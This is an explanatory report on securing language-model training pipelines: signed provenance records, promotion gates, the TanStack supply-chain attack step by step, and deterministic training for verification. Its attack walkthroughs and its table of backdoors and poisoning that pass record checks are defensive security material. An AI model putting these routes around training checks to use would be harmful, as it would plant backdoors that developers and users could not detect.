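Training records usually use two formats borrowed from software. In-toto attaches signed claims to the hash of a particular file, and SLSA specifies which claims to make about a build. SLSA's build record has fields for the kind of build, its settings, its inputs, the platform that ran it, the start and finish times, and by-products such as logs.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its training claims cover the dataset and how the developer sampled from it, the code, the container image and library versions, the optimizer's settings and random seeds, the chips and drivers, and the log of the run. Separate release claims cover details such as the file format, whether the model comes with its own code, and the results of malware scans and basic tests.

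Suppose Ana fine-tunes a public model on 10,000 customer-service conversations. Her company's training platform might write this record, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Support model, manifest of weight files, hash 7d1f |
| Kind of job | Fine-tuning |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.00001, three passes over the data, random seed 42 |
| Starting checkpoint | Public base model, hash a41c |
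| Dataset | 10,000 conversations, hash 93be |
| Training code | Repository version 5e07 |
| Container image | Hash c8d2 |
| Platform | train.example.com |
| Run | Job 1187, 3 June 2026, 09:00 to 15:40 |
| By-product | Training log, hash 0f6a |
| Signature | Made with the platform's key |

Ben runs the servers that will use the model. He checks the signature, hashes the weights he received, and compares the other entries with the company's list of approved values.

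| What an attacker does | What Ben finds | Does he catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the weights after the run | The weights' hash is not 7d1f | Yes |
| Trains a different model on a laptop and writes a record for it | The platform's signature is missing | Yes |
| Replaces the dataset before the run | Valid signature, but the dataset's hash is not 93be | Only if he has the approved hash |
| Starts from a backdoored copy of the base model | Valid signature, but the checkpoint's hash is not a41c | Only if he has the approved hash |
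| Edits the loss code in the repository | Valid signature, but a different code version | Only if he insists on a reviewed version |
| Plants bad conversations before the company approves the dataset | Everything matches | No |
| Alters the loss code in memory during the run | Everything matches | No |

If someone replaces the dataset before the run, the platform accurately records the replacement and signs the result. Ben would miss the change if he checked only the signature. He would also have missed the change to Orion, because a record of that build would probably have named the clean source in SolarWinds' repository.

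Records can also leave out inputs. *package v1*, the documentation for a software library that handles SLSA records, describes the list of inputs as "best effort" even at the highest current build level. If Ana's training script downloaded another library during the job, the platform might not list it.

### Who writes and signs the record

SLSA grades build platforms by how well they protect their records. According to SLSA's *Build*, Level 1 requires only that a record exists, which helps with mistakes and documentation. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, so users can detect tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a platform hardened against tampering during the build. Code running in the build cannot reach the signing key, and a separate control system generates or verifies every entry in the record.

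The signer matters because an intruder who controls a training job could falsify the job's record of its inputs. Ana's record is more useful if the platform computes the dataset's hash than if it copies a hash from her script.

*SLSA for Models*, an early demonstration, generated SLSA records for small image classifiers trained with TensorFlow and PyTorch on ordinary build services. It left training on GPUs to future work. It also noted that if a training framework turns out to have a flaw, a developer can use the records to find which of its models were built with the affected version. After the torchtriton attack, for example, a developer with complete records could have listed every training run that used the malicious package.

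### Admitting, quarantining or blocking a model

A promotion gate checks the record before it lets a model into a trusted environment, such as a training cluster or a serving system. The gate that Tan and colleagues propose checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans the packages and files for malicious code. It then admits the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and logs the reasons.

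In the worked example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint from a public hub, in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists what is missing, so the team can convert the file to a safer format or ask the publisher for a signature. If the company also has a sandbox, an isolated machine for testing suspicious files, it can open the checkpoint there. The gate would block the checkpoint if opening it caused an unexpected attempt to contact the internet.

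Ben could write similar rules for Ana's model. The gate would block the model if the hash of its weights did not match the record, quarantine it if the dataset was not on the approved list, and admit it otherwise. A model whose backdoor came from an approved dataset would pass. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks cannot fully detect backdoors.

Their paper is a proposal with no results. They plan to test the gate on a compromised package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors, and to measure delays, false alarms and how often staff make exceptions. The frequency of exceptions may matter most in practice, because if most public models arrive without records, the gate will quarantine most of them, and busy staff may start approving them without much examination.

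They also plan to count a step of an attack as covered if it triggers at least one of the gate's rules. That measure could overstate how well the gate works. For example, a gate that quarantined every unsigned model would score well on unsigned backdoored models without detecting any backdoors.

### Atlas and AIBoMGen

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a working system from Intel that runs beside each step of a training pipeline. It hashes all the step's inputs and outputs, signs a record of the step, and adds the record to a tamper-evident log like Sigstore's. Each record contains the hashes of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to its original data. The pipeline runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, which also supplies the signing key.

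Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT (a small language model) and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because writing the records took time, and saving earlier results cut checking time by up to half. They call these tests preliminary. The hardware protection covered the main processor but not GPUs, and they leave coordinating it across many machines to future work. Large pretraining runs use GPUs spread across many machines, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how much Atlas would slow them. In their security analysis, they explain how Atlas should resist each threat but report no attempted attacks.

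*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Ghent University that acts as a neutral observer of training. Users upload a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model with its own approved code. It then hashes the files and signs an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into the model. Users cannot run their own programs on the training machines, because those programs could falsify the record.

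Writing each record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. On the longest jobs, it added less than 0.2% to total time. But these were small TensorFlow jobs on one computer, and the files stayed small however long training ran. A larger model would take longer to hash, but this would still be very little time compared with weeks of training.

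AIBoMGen's strictness is also its main practical weakness, because it supports only a few approved types of training and researchers at AI companies constantly write new training code. It signs every record with the same key, so anyone who stole that key could forge any record. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass its checks.

| Design | Who signs | What its authors measured | What they left open |
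|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Protected hardware beside the pipeline | Under 8% extra training time on two fine-tuning tasks | GPUs, training across many machines, real attacks |
| AIBoMGen | The training platform | About 0.4 seconds per record on small jobs | Large models, custom code, links between records |
| Promotion gate | Whoever makes the claims, through Sigstore | Nothing yet | Detection, delay, false alarms, exceptions |

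### How malicious TanStack packages got valid records

TanStack's release system already produced signed provenance for its packages. The attack of 11 May 2026, which also cost OpenAI credentials, tested how much that provenance was worth. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how the attacker got inside:

1. The attacker proposed a code change to a TanStack repository. An automated job that measured the size of the packages ran the proposed code without anyone's approval.
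2. That code put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's automated jobs shared. It saved them under the name that the release job would look for.
3. The attacker removed the visible changes from the proposal and closed it. The altered files stayed in the cache.
4. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code began to run inside it.
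5. That code searched the memory of the program running the job and copied a temporary token that identified the job as TanStack's release process.
6. It used the token to publish the malicious packages directly.

NIST's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) reports that the malicious TanStack packages were published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC and that the attacker never modified the release instructions. The packages' records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and the build service, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the malware.

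Some news reports said that the packages had valid Level 3 records. SLSA disputes this in its analysis of the attack. The signatures were valid, but the record-keeping built into the npm registry meets only Level 2. The build service broke three of the isolation rules for Level 3:

- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key or identity that signs its records.
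- One build must not be able to leave anything behind that influences the next.

The SLSA project concludes that a platform that followed its rules would have prevented the cache poisoning. The project is defending its own standard, but the rules do describe how the attack worked. They would not have corrected the setting that let a stranger's code run. The project says that this mistake is outside the standard's scope and that attackers can exploit it for other purposes, such as stealing publishing credentials.

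Level 3 also would not stop every attack that starts inside a build. A malicious library that reached the build as an ordinary dependency could alter the output without touching the cache or the signing key. The platform would then sign an accurate record of a compromised build. In the later, cruder LiteLLM attack, the attacker pointed the release system at another repository. A provenance record should have named that repository, so a customer who accepted only builds from the usual one could have rejected the package.

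A monitoring alert for packages published by failed jobs would have exposed the TanStack attack within minutes, according to SLSA. The malware broke the project's tests, so the release job skipped its publishing step and failed, yet new packages still appeared on npm. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the problem from an outside researcher at about 19:50. TanStack considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer.

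heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since removed the dangerous setting and switched off its shared caches. GitHub, which runs the build service, stopped less trusted jobs from changing shared caches in June 2026. It also lets maintainers require a person to approve each npm release with a second login step, so a token stolen from a build is no longer enough to publish.

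### Applying the rules to a training cluster

Training clusters share caches too. Tokenizing a large dataset takes a long time, so teams may keep the result for later runs. If a small experiment can overwrite that copy, an intruder who controls the experiment can poison the main training run, and the record could still list the correct hash for the original text. SLSA recommends keeping caches separate and ideally naming each entry after all of its inputs. But an attacker can still store false contents under such a name, as happened with TanStack's cache entry, which was named after a hash of the project's dependency list. A developer also needs to restrict who can write to the cache and to hash the tokenized data before training on it.

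The signing key should be outside the training job. If the training script signed its own checkpoints, any malicious library it loaded could sign false records. A separate service could instead read each checkpoint from storage, hash it and sign the record. This service can confirm which file the job saved but not which calculation produced it, so it would not detect altered loss code.

Training machines often run one job after another, so malware from an early experiment could remain on the machine until a more important run. The SUNSPOT malware stayed on SolarWinds' build machine between builds in the same way. An operator can reduce this risk by reinstalling each machine from an image with a known hash before a major run. SLSA is drafting a Build Environment track for checking the build platform's components.

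A long training run cannot follow the third isolation rule literally, because a job that resumes after a crash needs the previous job's checkpoint. The platform could hash each checkpoint when saving it and check the hash before resuming. It would then write one record for each segment, the stretch of training between two saved checkpoints. Each record would begin with the final hash from the previous record, so replacing the weights in storage would produce a hash mismatch.

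Researchers' access is harder to restrict. At Level 3, nobody may influence a build except through settings listed in the record. But during a long run, staff might lower the learning rate, skip a bad batch or add data. A platform could require staff to make such changes through logged commands that a second person approves, and block direct logins to the machines. A developer could apply these rules only to runs that might lead to a release, leaving researchers free to experiment elsewhere. The gate would then have to reject checkpoints and datasets from the unrestricted part of the cluster unless someone had reviewed them.

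The alert that TanStack lacked does not transfer directly to model training. A package from a failed build is suspicious, but crashed training jobs often leave usable checkpoints. Better warning signs would be a checkpoint that appears when no job is running, or one whose hash has changed since the platform saved it.

### Does a record only move the trust?

Cesarano and Monperrus argued in April 2026 that even with SLSA and in-toto, anyone verifying an AI model has to trust the attestor, the system that signs the training record, because outsiders cannot check the model by repeating its training and comparing hashes. An intruder who controls the attestor or the training environment can obtain a valid record for a poisoned model.

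The TanStack attack supports much of this argument, and SLSA accepts part of it. Developers who use GitHub's current route to Level 3 have to run a shared build process instead of writing their own. SLSA says this moves the root of trust to whoever controls the shared process rather than removing it.

Moving trust can still make an attack harder. Suppose 300 people can write to a developer's checkpoint storage and six can administer the platform that signs its records. Without records, any of the 300 could swap a checkpoint. If the serving system accepts only checkpoints with a valid record, an attacker has to compromise the signing platform or one of the inputs it accepts. For software in general, SLSA recommends that a company choose a few systems to trust and defend them well, because it can't avoid trusting some. But an attacker who compromises one of those systems can falsify every record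 it signs.

Other checks restrict what an attacker can do through the inputs. SLSA version 1.2 added a Source Track, which records whether a code change went through the required review and who was involved. A gate could use that record to reject a model whose training code one engineer had changed alone. That check would not have helped against the TanStack attack, because the malicious code never entered the project's accepted source. Isolation would have blocked the route through the cache, and monitoring would have shortened the attack.

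SLSA also recommends independent rebuilds. A rebuild of TanStack's packages would not have contained the malware, because the rebuilders would not have used the poisoned cache. For software, a second build therefore provides evidence that does not depend on the first attestor.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the training pipeline to keep as much of this benefit as possible. Others can repeat steps such as preparing data and quantizing weights and compare the hashes, so only the training itself would have to rely on a signed record. The remainder, which Cesarano and Monperrus describe as small, is small only in the number of steps. Training takes most of the computing time and is the step where altered loss code would damage the model.

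An outsider who distrusts the developer gains less from any of these records, since the developer may own the platform that signs them. SLSA explicitly excludes producers that intentionally make malicious software. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a platform like theirs. Having hardware sign the record would also keep the developer from controlling the signature. Even a developer's own record can limit later lying if others receive a copy when the training happens. For example, a developer that had already given an auditor the hash of its dataset could not easily claim later that it had used a different dataset.

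### Models trained on other models

Many models derive from more than one earlier model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the answers of a teacher model. The student can inherit problems from the teacher as well as from its own starting checkpoint and data. If the teacher puts security holes into certain programs, its answers may teach the student to do the same. A merged model inherits from every model that went into it.

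SLSA can record a model with several parents because its record contains a list of inputs, which could include a teacher, a starting checkpoint and several datasets. Atlas already links each record to the records of its inputs. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore overstate the limitation when they say that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent such models because they assume that each file has a single parent. However, the formats lack an agreed way to describe each parent's role. They also have no standard place for the criteria used to select a model, such as the minimum safety score for release, even though changing that score can change which checkpoint a company ships.

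Suppose Ben distils Ana's support model into a smaller one. He runs her weights on his own servers to generate 50,000 answers, then trains the smaller model on them. The record for the answers lists her weights, 7d1f, and the record for the smaller model lists the answers. If Ana later finds that her base model, checkpoint a41c, had a backdoor, Ben can use these records and Ana's own to trace his model back to that checkpoint and test his model for the same backdoor.

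The chain would break if Ben had bought the answers from a company that keeps its weights private. He could hash the text he received but not the model that generated it. He could record the product's name and the date, but the company might have changed the weights behind that name without telling him.

A good record for the student also doesn't show how well the teacher's developer protected its own training. SLSA rates each file separately from its inputs, so a model from a Level 3 platform could have learned from a teacher with no record. Ben's gate would have to check every ancestor and include a rule for any without a record. AIBoMGen does not yet link a model's record to those of its ancestors.

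In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody could automate these withdrawals, because no software linked the dataset to all the models built from it.

Companies may want to keep such links private because their data licences may forbid disclosure, and a full record could reveal trade secrets or expose them to lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed statements that confirm a particular property without revealing all the evidence behind it. SLSA has a format that could help, in which a trusted checker examines the detailed records and signs a short summary of the result. A student model's developer could then learn that the teacher model had passed agreed checks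 without seeing the teacher's training data. Cesarano and Monperrus expect companies will probably need pressure from contracts or regulators before they disclose even that much.

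## Why do identical training runs produce different weights?

Rerunning the training and comparing hashes, as Ben did with Ana's program, would remove the need to trust a signed record, but two runs normally produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with them. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total of a long sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added, and a training cluster may use a different order each time. Developers can prevent this by fixing the order, as the Chinese company DeepSeek now does for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Getting the same weights from a different cluster or another make of chip is still much harder.

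### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but near 100 million it can represent only every eighth one. A computer using this format therefore rounds 99,999,999 to 100,000,000, and the same three numbers can give two answers:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

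In the second line, the 1 disappears when the computer rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000.

Training consists largely of such sums. A weight's gradient adds up contributions from every token in the batch, often millions of them. A GPU divides a large sum among its cores, and a cluster divides it among its GPUs. Suppose the numbers are 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, which really add up to 2:

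| How the work is divided | Partial sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One core adds all four in order | 100,000,000, then 0, then 1 | 1 |
| Two cores take the first and second halves | 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 | 0 |
| Two cores take alternate numbers | 0 and 2 | 2 |

All three results are correct by the rules of floating-point arithmetic. Real gradients rarely cancel this badly, and a different order normally changes only the last few digits.

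### What changes the order

Differences in timing can cause identical training runs to produce different weights. In some kernels (programs that run on a GPU), each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. This operation, called an atomic addition, prevents cores from overwriting each other's work but does not control their order. The cores finish in a slightly different order on each run, so the total can differ too.

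Parallel computing alone doesn't explain why identical runs differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices a thousand times and get identical bits every time, although many cores share the work. The kernels that compute a language model's predictions are all deterministic in this sense. Atomic additions make results vary mainly in the backward pass, the part of each training step that computes the gradients.

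Software can also switch between kernels, because a library may contain many for the same multiplication and choose among them by matrix size, chip type or a quick speed test. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran one such speed test on three types of NVIDIA GPU. It picked the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes. Repeating the test on a single GPU changed its choice for 1 of the 9, because some candidates were almost equally fast. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that even a driver update can change the result of an unchanged program.

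The cluster layout (how the developer divides the work among GPUs) affects the weights for the reason shown in the table above. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs processes part of the batch, and the cluster adds up their gradients. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each matrix. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that some ways of sharing a matrix don't change the result, because each GPU computes different outputs and no sum is split. In other layers, every GPU holds some of the terms of every output, so moving from two GPUs to four changes the result even if every kernel is deterministic.

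Runs can also differ for reasons other than rounding. Training programs draw random numbers to set the starting weights, to shuffle the data and, in a technique called dropout, to switch off parts of the model temporarily. A fixed seed makes these numbers repeatable only if every process draws them in the same order. Restarts make this harder. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. To continue exactly as before after a restart, the program has to restore its position in the data and the state of every random number generator, as well as the weights and optimizer state.

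A job may also restart with fewer GPUs. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that delivers identical batches regardless of the number of GPUs, as long as the data recipe stays the same. The tool removes one cause of divergence but leaves the order of the additions to other software.

### How fast the differences grow

A small difference carries over into every later training step. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces one case in a thousand-GPU run at ByteDance. A faulty kernel occasionally corrupted a few rows of the table that turns tokens into numbers. The faulty run had exactly the same loss as a correct one up to step 3,080, then differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. The error spread from one GPU to the others that shared the table, and most GPUs held wrong numbers by the time the loss curves visibly separated.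 Engineers spent five days on repeated experiments without finding the cause.

That error came from a bug, but ordinary rounding can spread in the same way. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on AMD and NVIDIA chips with each maker's standard software, using the same starting weights and data. The losses differed from the first step. The median gap over 200 steps was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest gaps were 13% and 20%. These runs used 4-bit numbers, which save memory and time but make training more sensitive. In a related test, doubling the number of GPUs changed 18 times as many predicted tokens with 4-bit numbers as with the more common 16-bit format.

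Runs that diverge can still produce equally good models. Google engineers retrained Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on Google's TPU chips instead of GPUs. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, report that the new model matched the original on text and tests that neither had trained on. This is good evidence that the published recipe works but poor evidence against tampering, because the models that Souly and colleagues backdoored in fine-tuning scored about as well as a clean one.

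### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually runs two systems at once, one to generate the model's answers and another to update the weights using the scored answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two often use different software and split the model over different numbers of GPUs, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Changing only the number of GPUs shifted one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test by more than 4%.

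Rounding makes runs differ more here than in pretraining, where the text is the same in every run. If a small rounding difference changes one token in the model's answer, the rest of the answer may change too, and the model then trains on different text.

Many developers also run the two systems asynchronously, so that one keeps generating answers while the other updates the weights. Which answers enter a batch, and which version of the weights generated them, then depends on how long each answer took. Deterministic kernels cannot remove this variation, so the developer has to process the answers in a set order or save the exact batch used in each step.

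Some open-source tools now offer reproducible reinforcement learning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34.35% slowdown from generating answers deterministically, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier method. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives settings for repeating an experiment bit for bit, but its example uses a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

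### Chips that make silent mistakes

A chip can also get a calculation wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The usual cause is a hidden defect that shows only under certain conditions or after long use. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites Meta's finding that about 1 in 1,000 of its machines is affected, and gives an expected rate of one event every one to two weeks in large training runs. At ByteDance, OpGuard has detected more than 21 cases.

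Silent data corruption may not show up in the loss curve. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss stayed similar on faulty machines while the weights drifted away from the correct ones. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some faults resemble harmless numerical noise, while others make the loss jump or fill the weights with invalid values. When their detector finds a suspicious update, it repeats the latest training step, which limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

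Small faults are harder to catch. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that its developers tested by corrupting numbers on purpose in two small models:

| Numbers corrupted at once | Faults detected, Llama 3.2-1B | Faults detected, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

It raised one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps.

Sabotage can look like one of these faults, as in the alleged case at ByteDance, and engineers on an ordinary cluster can also dismiss small mismatches as rounding error. On a deterministic cluster, two healthy runs must match exactly, so any mismatch needs an explanation. OpGuard applies this principle by holding constant the harmless causes of variation, such as seeds and the order in which GPUs combine their sums, and treating any remaining difference as a probable fault. In the runs Zhou and colleagues describe, this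 cut the time to find a bug from days to minutes.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

People use "reproducible" for several properties that differ greatly in difficulty. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* separates fixed seeds, which are cheap and make a run follow the same course, from bitwise determinism, which requires the kernels themselves to behave identically. Bitwise agreement in turn has three levels:

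| Level | What may differ between the runs | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup | Timing | Chips, software, settings and cluster layout |
| Across cluster layouts | The number of GPUs and how they share the work | Type of chip, model, data and settings |
| Across hardware makers | The chips and their makers' software | Model, data and the exact rules for rounding |

### The same setup

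DeepSeek (2026) describes how it made training deterministic for its V4 models, the largest of which it pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. The main changes were in the backward pass. In the attention layers, which relate each token to others in the text, the usual kernel used atomic additions. DeepSeek instead gave each core its own buffer, then added the buffers together in a fixed order.

V4 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. During the backward pass, several GPUs may write to the same buffer on another GPU in whatever order their data arrives. To avoid this, DeepSeek arranges the tokens in advance and gives each sender a separate space.

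DeepSeek also made its kernels batch-invariant, so the result for a token doesn't depend on its position in the batch. To do this, it had to replace NVIDIA's standard matrix library with its own and mostly give up a technique that splits one long sum among several cores. DeepSeek calls the overall overhead "minimal" without giving a percentage, and says its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases. It wanted determinism for debugging and for consistent behaviour between training and use, and does not mention tampering.

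Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of existing systems lists a 2% overhead for deterministic pretraining with Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, citing an October 2026 post by the company. Determinism is guaranteed only if the cluster layout stays the same.

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, deterministic mode reduced the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. The cores have to add their results in a fixed order, so many are idle until the earlier ones finish.

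DASH reduces the waiting by reordering the cores' work. Suppose four cores must each add to four totals. If they all begin with total 1, three of them must wait. DASH has the first core begin with total 1, the second with total 2 and so on. Each core then moves to the next total, returning to total 1 after total 4. No two cores need the same total at the same time, and the order of additions is still fixed. Language models need a modified order, because each token attends only to earlier ones and some cores would otherwise have less to do. DASH made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

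The 37.9% figure is compatible with the 2% figure because it covers only attention's backward pass, which is one part of a training step. A 37.9% loss of throughput makes that pass take about 1.6 times as long. If the pass normally took a tenth of the step, the whole step would take about 6% longer, or under 3% longer if DASH achieved its best speedup in the same case. Qiang and colleagues also note that determinism slows most other parts of a language model only slightly.

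### Across cluster layouts

A developer that changes the number of GPUs needs a way to add numbers that gives the same result on any number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues' method adds numbers in pairs, then adds the pair totals in pairs, and so on until one total remains, always following the same tree. Two GPUs each compute half of the tree and four each compute a quarter, so the pairs added are the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues built the method for generating answers, where it adds 22–63% to the running time, according to Rhyner and colleagues.

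Rhyner and colleagues tested CertiSum on whole training steps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD chips and changed the layout every 40 steps, moving between one, two and four GPUs and between three ways of dividing the work. The loss at every step and the saved weights and optimizer states all matched those of a single-GPU run bit for bit. Without CertiSum's exact sums, the loss diverged at step 41, immediately after the first change, and the gap reached 4.2%.

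### Across hardware makers

Different chips can produce different sums from the same numbers added in the same order. The specification for the 4-bit format that CertiSum uses leaves the precision and rounding of intermediate sums to each chip maker. Even successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs round differently inside their matrix units, and NVIDIA does not document the details.

One solution is to avoid those units. Cooper and colleagues used only the GPU's basic arithmetic, which follows a public standard, and got identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips in all seven test cases. But the tests covered only part of the model and only the generation of answers. *OPEN-1B*, a training run designed for outside auditing, ran about five times slower in order to be reproducible (*OPEN-1B*, 2026).

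CertiSum is faster because it relies on a different fact, that the order of additions cannot affect the result if none of them needs rounding. The values in its 4-bit format are small multiples of a common unit, so adding their products amounts to adding whole numbers. A 32-bit total can hold any whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If the absolute values of all the products add up to less than that, no partial sum can exceed it in any order, so no addition needs rounding.

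Adding up the absolute values for every output would take as much work as the original calculation. CertiSum instead computes a few statistics for each row of numbers while it converts them to 4 bits, then uses them to calculate an upper limit:

1. Take two rows, (1, −2, 3) and (4, 1, −2). Their products are 4, −2 and −6, and the absolute values add up to 12.
2. The absolute values in the first row add up to 6, and the largest in the second row is 4. The total in step 1 therefore cannot exceed 6 × 4 = 24.
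3. Since 24 is far below 16,777,216, CertiSum accepts the chip's ordinary result as exact.

If the limit is too high, CertiSum tries tighter ones, and if those also fail, it recalculates the sum exactly, using wider numbers. The four numbers in the earlier example would fail the test because their absolute values add up to 200,000,002. The exact calculation would then give 2, no matter how the GPUs divided the work.

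99.2% of the outputs fell within the limit on ordinary web text. The exact kernels still handle much of the computation, because CertiSum sends some types of calculation straight to them when the quick test would rarely succeed.

In 200-step runs, CertiSum produced identical losses, weights and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Each step took 11.8–60.5% longer than in similar 4-bit training without exact sums on larger inputs, and 15.4–77.3% longer on smaller ones. Steps took a further 16–22% longer on computer code than on web text. But on the larger inputs, CertiSum was at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training, so a developer that still trains in 16 bits might lose no time by switching.

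The tests were far smaller than a real pretraining run. Each run in the comparison between chip makers used about 820,000 tokens and at most four GPUs, while DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. The GPUs in that comparison also did not share any sums, and Rhyner and colleagues tested shared sums only on AMD chips. Nobody has yet demonstrated on a large cluster that results agree both between makers and when GPUs share sums. In principle, exact sums should agree at any scale, but every other operation in the training program must also give the same bits on both makers' chips.

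### What leading developers do

Large training runs can now be reproduced on a fixed setup, despite the common claim that they cannot. Hatta cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which calls the irreproducibility of machine learning largely a "myth" that careful engineering can dispel. DeepSeek-V4 is the best evidence at the frontier. Zhou and colleagues report an earlier example from Google, which built the training system for PaLM, its 2022 large language model, so that resuming from any checkpoint gave bitwise identical results. They add that such strict control of a whole system is rare.

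ByteDance takes a less strict approach, controlling the main causes of variation without forcing every run to be deterministic. It had used OpGuard in production for eight months when Zhou and colleagues wrote their paper. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say that the industry is increasingly adopting deterministic training as standard practice, but do not name the companies.

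OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have said publicly whether their current pretraining runs are deterministic, and PaLM is too old to show whether Google's Gemini runs are. NVIDIA now offers determinism that adds about 2% to training time, so a developer that goes without it probably either chose to or has custom kernels that would take a lot of work to rewrite.

Deterministic training mainly helps the developer, which has the data, the code and the right cluster. DeepSeek has released V4's weights but not the 33 trillion tokens it was trained on, so outsiders cannot repeat the run even if it was fully deterministic.

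## Can a developer repeat the work on separate systems and compare?

A developer has the data, code and machines to repeat its own work, so it can run a step on two separately controlled systems and check that the results match. SolarWinds began doing this with its software after the Sunburst attack. Repeating a whole training run for a leading model would cost roughly a billion dollars or more, but many other steps between raw data and released weights are cheap to repeat and can give exactly the same output.

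### SolarWinds' parallel builds

SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes a standard pipeline that developers use every day and a validation pipeline that repeats its builds. The validation pipeline has no internet connection, and almost nobody can access it. Both pipelines sign a record of each step, and SolarWinds checks whether the same source code produced the same files in both. A third pipeline runs security checks. According to SolarWinds' *Secure by Design*, no single person has access to all three environments.

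SolarWinds' chief executive gave a slightly different account in Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews*, saying that the company builds each release three times and approves it only if all three hashes match. If two builds differ, the third can help identify which one is probably wrong.

Some files never match. Windows installers, for example, differ from one build to the next, so SolarWinds compares the program files inside them instead.

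The method assumes that an intruder would have to corrupt every environment in the same way. The hard part is getting into all of them. The intruder could then plant malware in each one on a different day and have it wait for the right build, as SUNSPOT did, so TechRadar's *The inside story of the infamous SolarWinds hack* overstates the difficulty when it says the attacks would have to happen at precisely the same moment.

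How hard it is to break into every environment depends on how separate they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking into each of three environments. If those chances are independent, the chance of breaking into all three is 1 in 8,000. But if the intruder also has a 1 in 100 chance of stealing an administrator account that opens all three, that route is 80 times as likely to succeed. This is why it matters that nobody at SolarWinds can open all three environments.

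### The price of a second training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run from the number of arithmetic operations it needs:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

In mid-2026 the research group Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The formula then gives a price for a duplicate:

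1. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, it performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ an hour.
2. The run would therefore take about 470 million GPU-hours.
3. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $940 million.

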